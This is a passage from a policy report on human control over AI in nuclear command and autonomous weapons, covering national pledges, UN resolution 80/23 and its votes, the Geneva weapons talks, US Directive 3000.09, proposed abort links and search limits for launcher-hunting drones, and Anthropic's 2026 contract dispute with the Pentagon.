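The American wording has also changed. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report dropped that phrase and added "in all cases". Read strictly, the 2022 wording requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in a long chain might satisfy the 2026 wording. But officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical. The Arms Control Association treats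 the 2026 sentence as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy, which is probably how its drafters meant it.

Both American versions also cover decisions to terminate nuclear use, which none of the other statements mention. The wording in Congress's defence act for fiscal 2025 is narrower and refers only to "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

The wording affects how easily a government could defend automatic retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin argued that their American dead hand would leave the decision to the president, who would choose the responses in advance. A government could make the same argument under the Biden–Xi statement, but it would be much harder to make under the August 2022 formula, because software would assess the attack and match it to a response with no person involved.

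Russia's promise would probably allow its Perimeter launch system. If leaders must switch the system on and officers in a bunker play some part in the launch, Russia can say that human judgment is decisive. The 2026 report therefore only partly fills the gap that led Schwartz and Horowitz to choose Russia for their survey experiments.

### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea. Israel doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can't easily promise how it would control them.

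By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, though it also gives Kim Jong Un sole command. The law doesn't define "automatically", which may mean that officers would carry out a standing order, and it doesn't mention AI. Either way, North Korea is warning potential attackers that killing Kim might not prevent retaliation.

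### Russia's case against "meaningful human control"

Russia objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" on legal grounds. In comments it made in December 2024 on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force, according to an unofficial translation that the Arms Control Association quotes. It also described several ways to exercise control.

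But Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. It rejected other common wording for the same reason, including "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and the requirement that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The objection has some force, because scholars disagree about whether meaningful control requires the power to recall a weapon in flight. If a treaty used the phrase without settling that question, one state could accuse another of breaking the law by firing an ordinary cruise missile. States would also struggle to train officers to meet an undefined standard.

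The vagueness of "human control" isn't reason enough for states to avoid the term. The laws of war already depend on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which armies and courts have had to interpret over time. Negotiators could also define human control by listing what a person must know and be able to do, as several governments proposed in 2024. Russia's objection to the term's vagueness would be more convincing if Russia had offered a definition, since its own phrase, "a decisive role", is no more precise.

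Other governments disagree about what the law already requires. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that support grew at the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons for the phrase about context-appropriate control that Russia had rejected. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that humanitarian law already implies human control and judgment. The United States considered human control and judgment useful guidance for complying with the law, but not legal requirements. India and Israel asked, among other things, whether people would have to have control in every phase, from design to use.

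In Austria's view, an attack without enough human control may already be illegal, while in the United States' view it is lawful, however little human control it involves, as long as it complies with existing rules such as the requirement to distinguish civilians from military targets.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico tried to turn the separate promises into a common standard by proposing a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). The United Nations library record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23.

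The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will stay under human control and won't "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They should also explain how they put these policies into practice, as far as national security allows.
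3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in disarmament forums.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026.

The first paragraph goes further than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the whole system that warns, advises and transmits orders. The second is narrower in one respect. Software that recommends a nuclear strike doesn't initiate a decision by itself, so a state could rely heavily on such software and still publish the policy the Assembly wants. The request to "operationalize" the policy is more demanding, because states would have to explain who does what.

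In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern that AI could shorten the time for a response, distort the information that leaders receive, or produce false output through malfunctions, intrusion or bias. It also takes note of the promise by the United States and China, and of the broader one by France and the United Kingdom, but doesn't mention that the United States joined the broader promise in 2022.

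"Demands" is a strong word, but the resolution isn't legally binding.

### Who voted against it, and why

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). All the opponents except the Central African Republic had voted against the draft earlier in committee, where the result was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

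The Assembly voted on two related resolutions the same day. The one on military AI in general passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the one on lethal autonomous weapons passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. A dash in the table means the state neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

| State | AI in nuclear command | Military AI | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
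| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | – | – |
| United Kingdom | Against | – | – |
| China | Abstained | – | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | – | – |
| Pakistan | Abstained | – | – |

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary for a Singapore research school, summarises the reasons governments gave. Russia said it was premature for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the text left out AI risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and what they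 disclose.

The Western objection is accurate, but it is a weak reason for voting against a demand for human control. The preamble mentions opportunities from AI only for disarmament and its verification, and doesn't mention that better processing might catch a false alarm or give leaders more time. However, a state could use AI for both of those purposes and keep people in charge. The three governments could have abstained, as China did, or supported the text and explained their reservation.

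They may have objected more to who was setting the standard than to the standard itself. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. This fits the American position on the wider resolution. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now warned of a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology. Six months later, the United States repeated its own promise on nuclear weapons to the NPT conference.

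The United States continued to withdraw from joint statements in 2026. That February, it and China declined to sign the declaration of the summit that followed up the 2024 Blueprint, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). Thirty-five states signed. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes states' first UN gathering on military AI, a three-day "informal exchange" held in Geneva in June. The wider resolution had called for that meeting, over American and Russian opposition.

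### The autonomous weapons talks in 2026

Any international rule covering conventional drones that hunt for launchers would most likely come from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

The negotiators first had to agree on which weapons they were discussing. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to remove it. The word matters for nuclear-linked targets because a drone could destroy an unstaffed radar or an empty bomber without killing anyone. The ICRC suggested adding that a weapon isn't excluded just because a particular use of it causes no deaths. The proposal won wide support, initially even from Israel and the United States.

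States also disagreed about whether a weapon must *identify* a target, as well as select and attack it, to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the definition, to exclude ordinary guided missiles. Most other states thought selecting a target already involves identifying it. Under the narrower definition, a government might argue that a munition that attacks any source of a certain type of radar signal doesn't identify targets and so falls outside the rules. But such a munition is especially likely to hit a nuclear warning radar by mistake.

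In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft text. France and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states among them. A year later, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

The convention's members then met for a week in November 2026 to decide what to do with it. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued informally. EU diplomats said the United Kingdom, Israel, South Korea,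 Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. They softened their position in the final hours because they feared ending up with no agreement. At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the negotiators announced that states would "elaborate" an instrument under humanitarian law and that the expert group would report in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, so the eventual rules could be binding or voluntary.

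According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it more pessimistically. The UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026. The word "elaborate" is a small gain because it commits states to writing something, but they have two years to dispute what that will be.

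The General Assembly decides by majority, so it can't be blocked in this way. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the Assembly can't impose rules on the states that vote against its resolutions, which in 2025 included the United States, Russia and Israel.

### Whether any text covers conventional counterforce strikes

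The promises apply to nuclear strikes on another state's nuclear forces, such as its missile silos, but none of these texts sets a rule for conventional strikes on those forces.

China's white paper comes closest to promising human control over AI in strikes on nuclear forces. Its phrase "all relevant weapons systems" isn't limited to nuclear weapons and could include a conventional missile that uses AI. But China hasn't said which systems are relevant, and the stated purpose of control is to prevent "unauthorized actions". That purpose wouldn't rule out an attack that commanders had authorised on the advice of faulty software. Russia's 2024 comment on human control also covers weapons with AI in general, but lets each state choose its own means of control.

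A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would help only partly. Bruun and colleagues explain that most proposals have two tiers, banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law and restricting the rest. Humanitarian law exists to protect civilians and limit suffering, so it has the same gap as Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules. A drone that destroys a nuclear launcher on an empty road may comply fully. The restrictions could still reduce the danger indirectly, for example by limiting how long and how widely a weapon may search.

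Pakistan's complaint that resolution 80/23 left out risks beyond nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could apply to this gap, although the summary of its reasons doesn't mention counterforce strikes. Seven months before the vote, Pakistani officers had faced an Indian missile whose warhead they couldn't identify. They could not have learned from India's promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control how India had chosen the missile's target.

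A rule for such attacks would have to cover the target as well as the weapon. States could, for example, require a senior official to approve any conventional attack on a known nuclear-linked target. But they would need some idea of which targets are nuclear-linked, and their rivals have good reason not to publish a list. Russia wouldn't reveal where its mobile launchers are to help others avoid them. Warning radars are a better place to start because they are large, fixed and already visible in satellite images.

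### Proposals from American and Chinese researchers

Researchers from the two countries have discussed these problems longer than their governments have. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. The Tsinghua centre counts 14 rounds of talks and three reports on AI terminology. Agreeing on terms is slow, but two governments that promise "human control" should know whether they mean the same thing by it.

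Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes official exchanges that aren't negotiations. Each side would describe how it identifies, assesses and reduces a specific risk that both recognise. They would update each other regularly, and perhaps promise to make contact sooner if something urgent happens. The paper notes that the Biden–Xi statement wasn't a formal agreement.

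This approach avoids the hardest disputes because nobody has to accept limits or inspections. Suppose one government discovers that a software update can make its warning system report missiles that don't exist. If it told the other side how to test for the fault, both would be safer. But it would also reveal that its warning system had been unreliable and how someone might fool it again. The exchanges would therefore probably work better for general methods, such as how to test a model before deploying it, than for faults in a system still in use.

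Under a Chinese proposal from CISS, the United States and China would first encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle in their existing promise, and could take it to the UN. They could then extend it beyond nuclear weapons to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", beginning with unofficial talks about which systems those are.

The first part would ask Britain and France to endorse something weaker than the formula they signed in 2022, which covers both informing and executing decisions. It would make more sense to ask China and Russia to accept that broader formula. The second part is more relevant to counterforce strikes, because a long-range conventional missile that can destroy silos might well count as a strategic system. If it did, the principle would for the first time cover a weapon because of what it can do to a nuclear force.

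However, unofficial agreement doesn't guarantee official action. Jiang (2026) recalls an earlier US–Chinese dialogue, organised with the Carnegie Endowment, that drew attention to cyberattacks affecting both nuclear and conventional systems. The two governments didn't include its points in their policies. This precedent isn't encouraging, because that dialogue also dealt with non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command.

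US and Chinese officials have had little contact on AI. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the leaders didn't discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to CNAS (2026). The think tank urged Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and hand the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to experts. The two governments have since announced that they will resume their dialogue on AI.

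### What a promise is worth if nobody can check it

RealClearWire compares a possible US–Chinese deal on AI with Cold War agreements to limit missiles, and points out that Washington and Moscow didn't trust each other either. The comparison doesn't mention that the two governments could check those limits partly by counting silos in satellite photographs. Such photographs can't show whether a person or a program approves a launch.

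Inspectors on the ground would also struggle to establish which software was running, what it was connected to and whether it could act without approval. Even if they found nothing wrong, officers could install a different version after the inspection. In a system like the one Lowther and McGiffin propose, someone could change from manual to automatic mode just by flipping a switch. Inspectors who saw officers approve every step in an exercise still wouldn't know whether those officers would question the machine in a real crisis.

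Governments also have good reason to refuse inspections, because a detailed account of a command system would show a rival which links to cut in a decapitation strike. The state with the most vulnerable nuclear force may therefore be the least willing to show that people control it, even if people do control it. ORF notes that secrecy about AI in nuclear command makes other states more suspicious and so increases the pressure to compete.

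An unverified promise is stronger evidence when a state is less likely to make it falsely. Suppose outsiders think there is a 90 per cent chance that a state keeps people in control of its launches. If 80 per cent of states that keep people in control would sign a declaration saying so, but 60 per cent of states that don't would sign it too, a signature raises the chance only to 92 per cent. If fear of exposure meant that just 10 per cent of states without human control would sign, a signature would raise it to almost 99 per cent. Leaks, defectors and a free press make false promises riskier, so the same promise is stronger evidence from a more open state.

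Mennesson and Harjani defend the declarations on other grounds, arguing that resolution 80/23 creates a common reference point and a place to keep discussing human control, which may gradually produce norms and confidence-building measures. They see the nuclear-weapon states' opposition as a sign that even non-binding texts matter. That inference is a little hasty, because governments also vote against texts they consider useless or badly drafted.

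The American promise is better evidence that the norm has some strength, because it survived a change of government. The Trump administration opposed all three resolutions in December 2025 and refused to sign the summit declaration in February 2026, yet in May it restated the Biden administration's position on nuclear launch. But the promise may also have survived because it requires so little of the government. Few presidents would want to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war, and no government is publicly known to have abandoned a weapon or a command system to keep its promise.

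Governments have been much less restrained about AI in the parts of the process that their promises describe vaguely or not at all. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, in a comparison reproduced by ORF, found interest in using AI for early warning, command decisions and targeting in American, Chinese and Russian discussions. Russian sources also mention using it to plan retaliation. These uses would not break a promise to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they would influence what those people know and which options they see.

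Promises of human control probably work best against automation that a state wants others to know about. Schwartz and Horowitz's imagined Russian threat depends on NATO believing that a computer will launch the missiles. A leader who made that threat would openly break such a promise, and other governments could respond without inspecting anything. If a state secretly built a dead hand only to guarantee retaliation, other governments wouldn't know the promise had been broken until the system fired.

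Publishing policies, as requested in resolution 80/23, would also help a little. Outsiders can't inspect the software, but they could compare the wording from year to year and ask why, for example, a phrase about critical actions had disappeared. Legislators and officers inside the country could ask too, and some of them would be able to find out.

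## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the dispute over continuous control

The United States has published enough of its rules for readers to test how they apply to a particular weapon. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 deal with nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), deals with autonomy in weapons of any kind.

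### The nuclear rules and their status in 2026

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop for every critical action is the broadest American commitment, but it is a policy statement that any administration can replace.

Section 1638 requires less than its place in a statute suggests. The AGORA legal database entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, which has two parts. The first gives Congress's opinion that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, as long as it doesn't expose the country's most critical strategic assets to greater risk. The second declares a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions.

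The reference to validating messages is useful because it covers forged or corrupted launch orders, which most promises of human control leave out. But the section creates no penalty or duty to report, and it doesn't require a person to check warnings or lists of options before they reach the president.

Neither text has a formal successor. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he had no plans for a new posture review because the first Trump administration's 2018 review was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Pentagon later began a less formal "nuclear strategy review", led by Colby. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites a report that he wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement that US nuclear forces be able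 to destroy much of a rival's arsenal before the rival can use it. Damage limitation is the counterforce mission, so the review may change how much the United States relies on nuclear weapons for that mission.

Because Colby prefers the 2018 review, it is unclear whether the 2022 review still applies. But the administration repeated the promise of a human in the loop to other governments in May 2026, so that part still seems to be policy.

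A month later, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". A framework issued with the 2024 memorandum had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove a human from the critical steps of a nuclear decision. That prohibition appears to have lapsed. The new memorandum provides for a classified annex, but the public can't know whether it contains a replacement. Nothing suggests that the administration wants automated launch, but the promise now rests mainly on a report to a diplomatic conference instead of an instruction to the agencies that would have to keep it.

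### What the directive requires

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, applies the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision kept this phrase. CNAS (2023) noted that changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats had built their position at the UN around it.

The phrase requires less than many people assume. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The primer also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised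 the directive's revision for missing a chance to clear up this ambiguity.

The directive's more specific requirements matter more than the phrase. The department must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators need controls they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and false signals, so a program fooled by a decoy has failed even if its code worked as written.

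The June 2026 memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if a hurried revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

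As of early December 2026, the department doesn't appear to have published a new version of the directive. It may have issued one that isn't public, although a 2023 law requires it to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days. In June a Senate committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would stop a defence secretary from deleting the phrase but leave it as flexible as before.

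### A drone sent against missile launchers

Suppose a US commander wants to send conventional drones into a region where another state hides its mobile missile launchers. Each drone will search by itself, recognise launchers by their shape and attack them.

The commander's staff first have to decide whether the drone counts as autonomous. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone sent to attack any launcher of a certain type in a valley is therefore autonomous. If it is sent to attack the four launchers that left a garrison at dawn, it may count as semi-autonomous even though it has to find them itself. The crew's procedures must then maximize the chance that the sensor will detect only those four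 when it switches on.

This distinction decides who has to approve the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the directive's senior review. Nor do supervised systems that defend bases, ships, vehicles or drones, or systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. A drone that hunts for launchers fits none of these exceptions, so three officials must approve it before formal development:

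- the under secretary for policy
- the under secretary for research and engineering
- the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff

Before the armed forces can field the weapon, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. Colby is the under secretary for policy, so at least one reviewer also works on nuclear strategy. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent, but the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

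These officials review a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone uses it, and none of them has to approve the attack. The directive leaves each use to commanders, who must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. The president would almost certainly decide whether to start attacking a nuclear-armed rival's launchers, but the directive doesn't require that. Once a war is under way, the rules of engagement might let a much more junior officer send the next drone.

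A nuclear warhead on the same drone would change the later stages more than the earlier ones:

| | Conventional drone | Nuclear-armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that apply | Directive 3000.09 | The directive, the 2022 promise and section 1638 |
| Who approves the weapon | Senior officials, before development and before fielding | The same officials, since the directive doesn't exempt nuclear weapons |
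| Who orders the attack | A commander with authority under the rules of engagement | Only the president |
| Human role up to launch | "Appropriate" judgment | A person in the loop for each critical action |
| Choice of target in flight | Software may choose | Software probably may not choose |
| Recall after launch | Not explicitly required | Not explicitly required |

The answer about choosing a target in flight is an interpretation of the 2022 promise, which requires a human in the loop for actions critical to executing the president's order. A nuclear-armed drone's choice of which launcher to destroy would surely be such an action. The same choice by a conventional drone is acceptable after a review, even if the launcher it destroys carries a nuclear missile.

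### What the review can miss

The directive aims mainly to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to attack. If a drone destroys the launcher its commander meant to hit, the engagement is intended, so the risk of nuclear retaliation doesn't count as a failure of the weapon.

The reviewers could still take that risk into account. The directive requires testing and controls to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which are far worse for a weapon that operates near nuclear launchers. A weapon also needs a new review if its intended targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. But a nuclear launcher and a conventional one may be nearly identical trucks, and the department itself judges whether the difference is substantial.

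Several kinds of operations against nuclear-linked targets don't require the senior review. The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations or unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a drone that only follows launchers and reports their positions. A drone that selects and jams radars by itself is an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from the review because it uses non-lethal, non-physical force. Jamming a nuclear warning radar at the wrong moment could alarm its owner as much as bombing it.

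A weapon can also change category through its settings. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, some weapons fielded as semi-autonomous can operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy restrict them. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without specific approval. Even so, a unit that loses its video link during a battle could select one menu option to turn on the capability that the senior officials never reviewed.

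### The case for control until impact

The US directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require anyone to be able to stop a drone after launch. Supporters of continuous control think someone should be able to stop it at any point until impact.

One reason is the scale of the consequences. If destroying a launcher with a conventional weapon could provoke the same response as destroying it with a nuclear one, it is odd for the standard of control to depend on the type of warhead. This is a good argument for stricter control of such attacks but a weaker one for continuous control, because the strictest US rules, those for nuclear weapons, don't require recall either.

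One argument for continuous control is that circumstances may change during the flight. The two governments may agree on a ceasefire, or an analyst may discover that the launchers carry nuclear missiles. Suppose news that would make the commander cancel the attack arrives on average once every 100 hours. The chance that it arrives during a 30-minute missile flight is 0.5 per cent. The Harpy NG can circle for nine hours, and the chance that the news arrives during a search of that length is almost 9 per cent. Being able to stop a weapon is therefore much more useful for drones that search for hours than for missiles that arrive quickly.

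Supporters also want someone to be able to correct errors. For example, a working abort command could have destroyed the BrahMos missile that India says it fired into Pakistan by accident in 2022 before it crossed the border. That error was easy to recognise because no missile should have been flying at all, but many errors are less obvious.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Intercepted radio messages, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He could have stopped the shooting at any time, but he had no sign that he should until it was too late.

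Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, with AI pointing out contradictions in the evidence. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is little clutter, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean. Strikes on nuclear-linked targets can be dangerous even there, since sinking the intended submarine in an empty ocean could still start a nuclear war.

### Horowitz's objections

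Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, led the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when the department revised it in 2023. He argued in 2025 that constant human control over a weapon is nearly impossible technically. An opponent can jam the link to the weapon, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile today.

He is right that no government can guarantee a working link, least of all to a submerged drone. But supporters of continuous control could instead ask for a link that works most of the time and a safe rule for when it fails.

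How hard a link is to jam depends on how much data it has to carry. Live video may need 2 million bits per second, while an abort order is a short code that a transmitter could send at 100 bits per second. If both signals use the same power and frequency band, each bit of the abort code carries 20,000 times as much energy as a bit of video. A jammer would then need about 20,000 times as much power to block the code, or would have to come about 140 times closer. An enemy who broke into the abort link could also do less harm, because a forged abort order would save the launcher but couldn't redirect the drone.

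An operator with only an abort link can stop the attack after a ceasefire but can't see that the drone is diving at the wrong target, such as a fuel truck. "Continuous control" combines two powers, watching the weapon and stopping it, and Horowitz's objection is much stronger against watching than against stopping.

When a drone loses its link to its operator, it can carry on or turn back. Suppose an enemy jams 60 of 100 drones. If the jammed drones are programmed to carry on, operators can stop only the other 40. If they are programmed to turn back, operators can stop every attack that continues, but the enemy has defeated 60 drones by jamming them.

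During the Cold War, US Air Force nuclear bombers flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a broken radio would have prevented an attack. Commanders today would resist the same rule for drones because an enemy could easily stop them by jamming their communications. In attacks on nuclear forces, though, this weakness has an advantage, because a weapon that fails when jammed is less useful for a disarming strike and gives the rival less reason to fire first.

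Ballistic missiles are a weaker precedent for autonomous drones than they seem. A ballistic missile flies to coordinates that people chose and arrives within about 40 minutes. States accept that they can't recall a nuclear one partly because they control its launch so tightly. With a conventional drone that searches for missile launchers, software picks the target, and a fairly junior officer may be able to order the launch. If nobody can stop the drone after that, the precedent of nuclear missiles suggests controlling its launch more strictly.

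Horowitz's side could add that leaders may be more willing to launch a weapon if they can recall it. A president might send drones towards a rival's launchers as a warning, planning to call them back. The rival would see the drones coming without knowing about that plan. Its leaders might disperse or fire their missiles before the president gave the order to abort.

### Limits on area, time and target

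Less demanding proposals would set limits before the flight instead of requiring control during it. The directive already requires a weapon to stay within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, but it sets no maximum for either.

Searching a smaller area makes the drone much less likely to mistake a truck for a launcher. Suppose there is one large truck for every 10 square kilometres and the software mistakes 1 per cent of trucks for launchers. If a launcher disappeared five minutes ago, the drone has to search about 35 square kilometres, as in the earlier example. It will come across three or four trucks, with about a 3 per cent chance of mistaking at least one for a launcher. If the launcher disappeared half an hour ago, the area is 1,260 square kilometres, the drone may come across 126 trucks, and the chance of at least one mistake is 72 per cent.

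Time limits work similarly and also reduce the chance that a ceasefire or new intelligence arrives while the drone is still searching. Neither limit helps if the drone finds the right launcher but the attack itself is a mistake.

A limit on target types could directly exclude anything nuclear. This works for large warning radars, because planners know where they are and can program the drone to stay out of a zone around each one. It works badly for launchers that can fire both nuclear and conventional missiles, because the drone can't tell from the outside which kind a launcher is carrying. A strict rule would protect all such launchers, and a state at war would be unlikely to accept that if they were firing conventional missiles at its cities.

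### An abort link for nuclear-linked targets only

Another compromise would require an abort link only on weapons aimed at nuclear-linked targets, which would spare armies the expense of fitting one to every drone. The directive's existing text arguably allows this. It requires a weapon's controls to match the potential consequences of an error, so the senior officials could refuse to approve a launcher-hunting drone that has no abort link. They could also cite the June 2026 memorandum, which requires AI systems in national security to be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. But the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, so the officials may not read it as requiring an abort link.

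This rule only works if the commander knows before launch that the target is nuclear-linked. But the most worrying accidents are those in which nobody expected to hit such a target, such as when a drone sent to destroy air defences finds a nuclear warning radar. A rule based on where the weapon will fly would be safer than one based on its intended target. Any drone that searches within range of a known missile garrison, submarine base or warning radar would then need the link, whatever its official target.

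Each safeguard deals with some errors and misses others:

| What goes wrong | Limits on area, time and target | Abort link | Senior approval of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone mistakes a truck for a launcher | Makes it less likely | Helps only if the operator can see the truck | No help |
| A ceasefire begins during the flight | Helps if the time limit is short | Helps if the link works | No help |
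| A launcher turns out to carry a nuclear missile | Helps near known nuclear sites | Helps if someone finds out in time | Helps if advisers foresaw it |
| The rival mistakes a limited attack for a disarming strike | Little help | Little help | The best chance of preventing it |

The last error could be the most destructive, and control in flight does least to prevent it. For a conventional missile aimed at fixed coordinates, approval by a senior official who understands the nuclear risk is probably a better safeguard than a communications link. A drone that searches for hours needs both, along with a narrow search area and an instruction to break off when it loses contact. This combination is technically feasible for aircraft. The main obstacle is military, because these limits make the drone less effective against an enemy who can jam it.

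### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The directive binds the US armed forces but not the companies that sell them AI. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disputed whether a supplier could impose a stricter limit than the government's own.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to a later court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

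In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

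The department had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which the department had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by that law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

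The appeals court ruled on whether the department could exclude a supplier, not on whether autonomous weapons are safe or whether Claude is fit to control one. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls the ruling troubling because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

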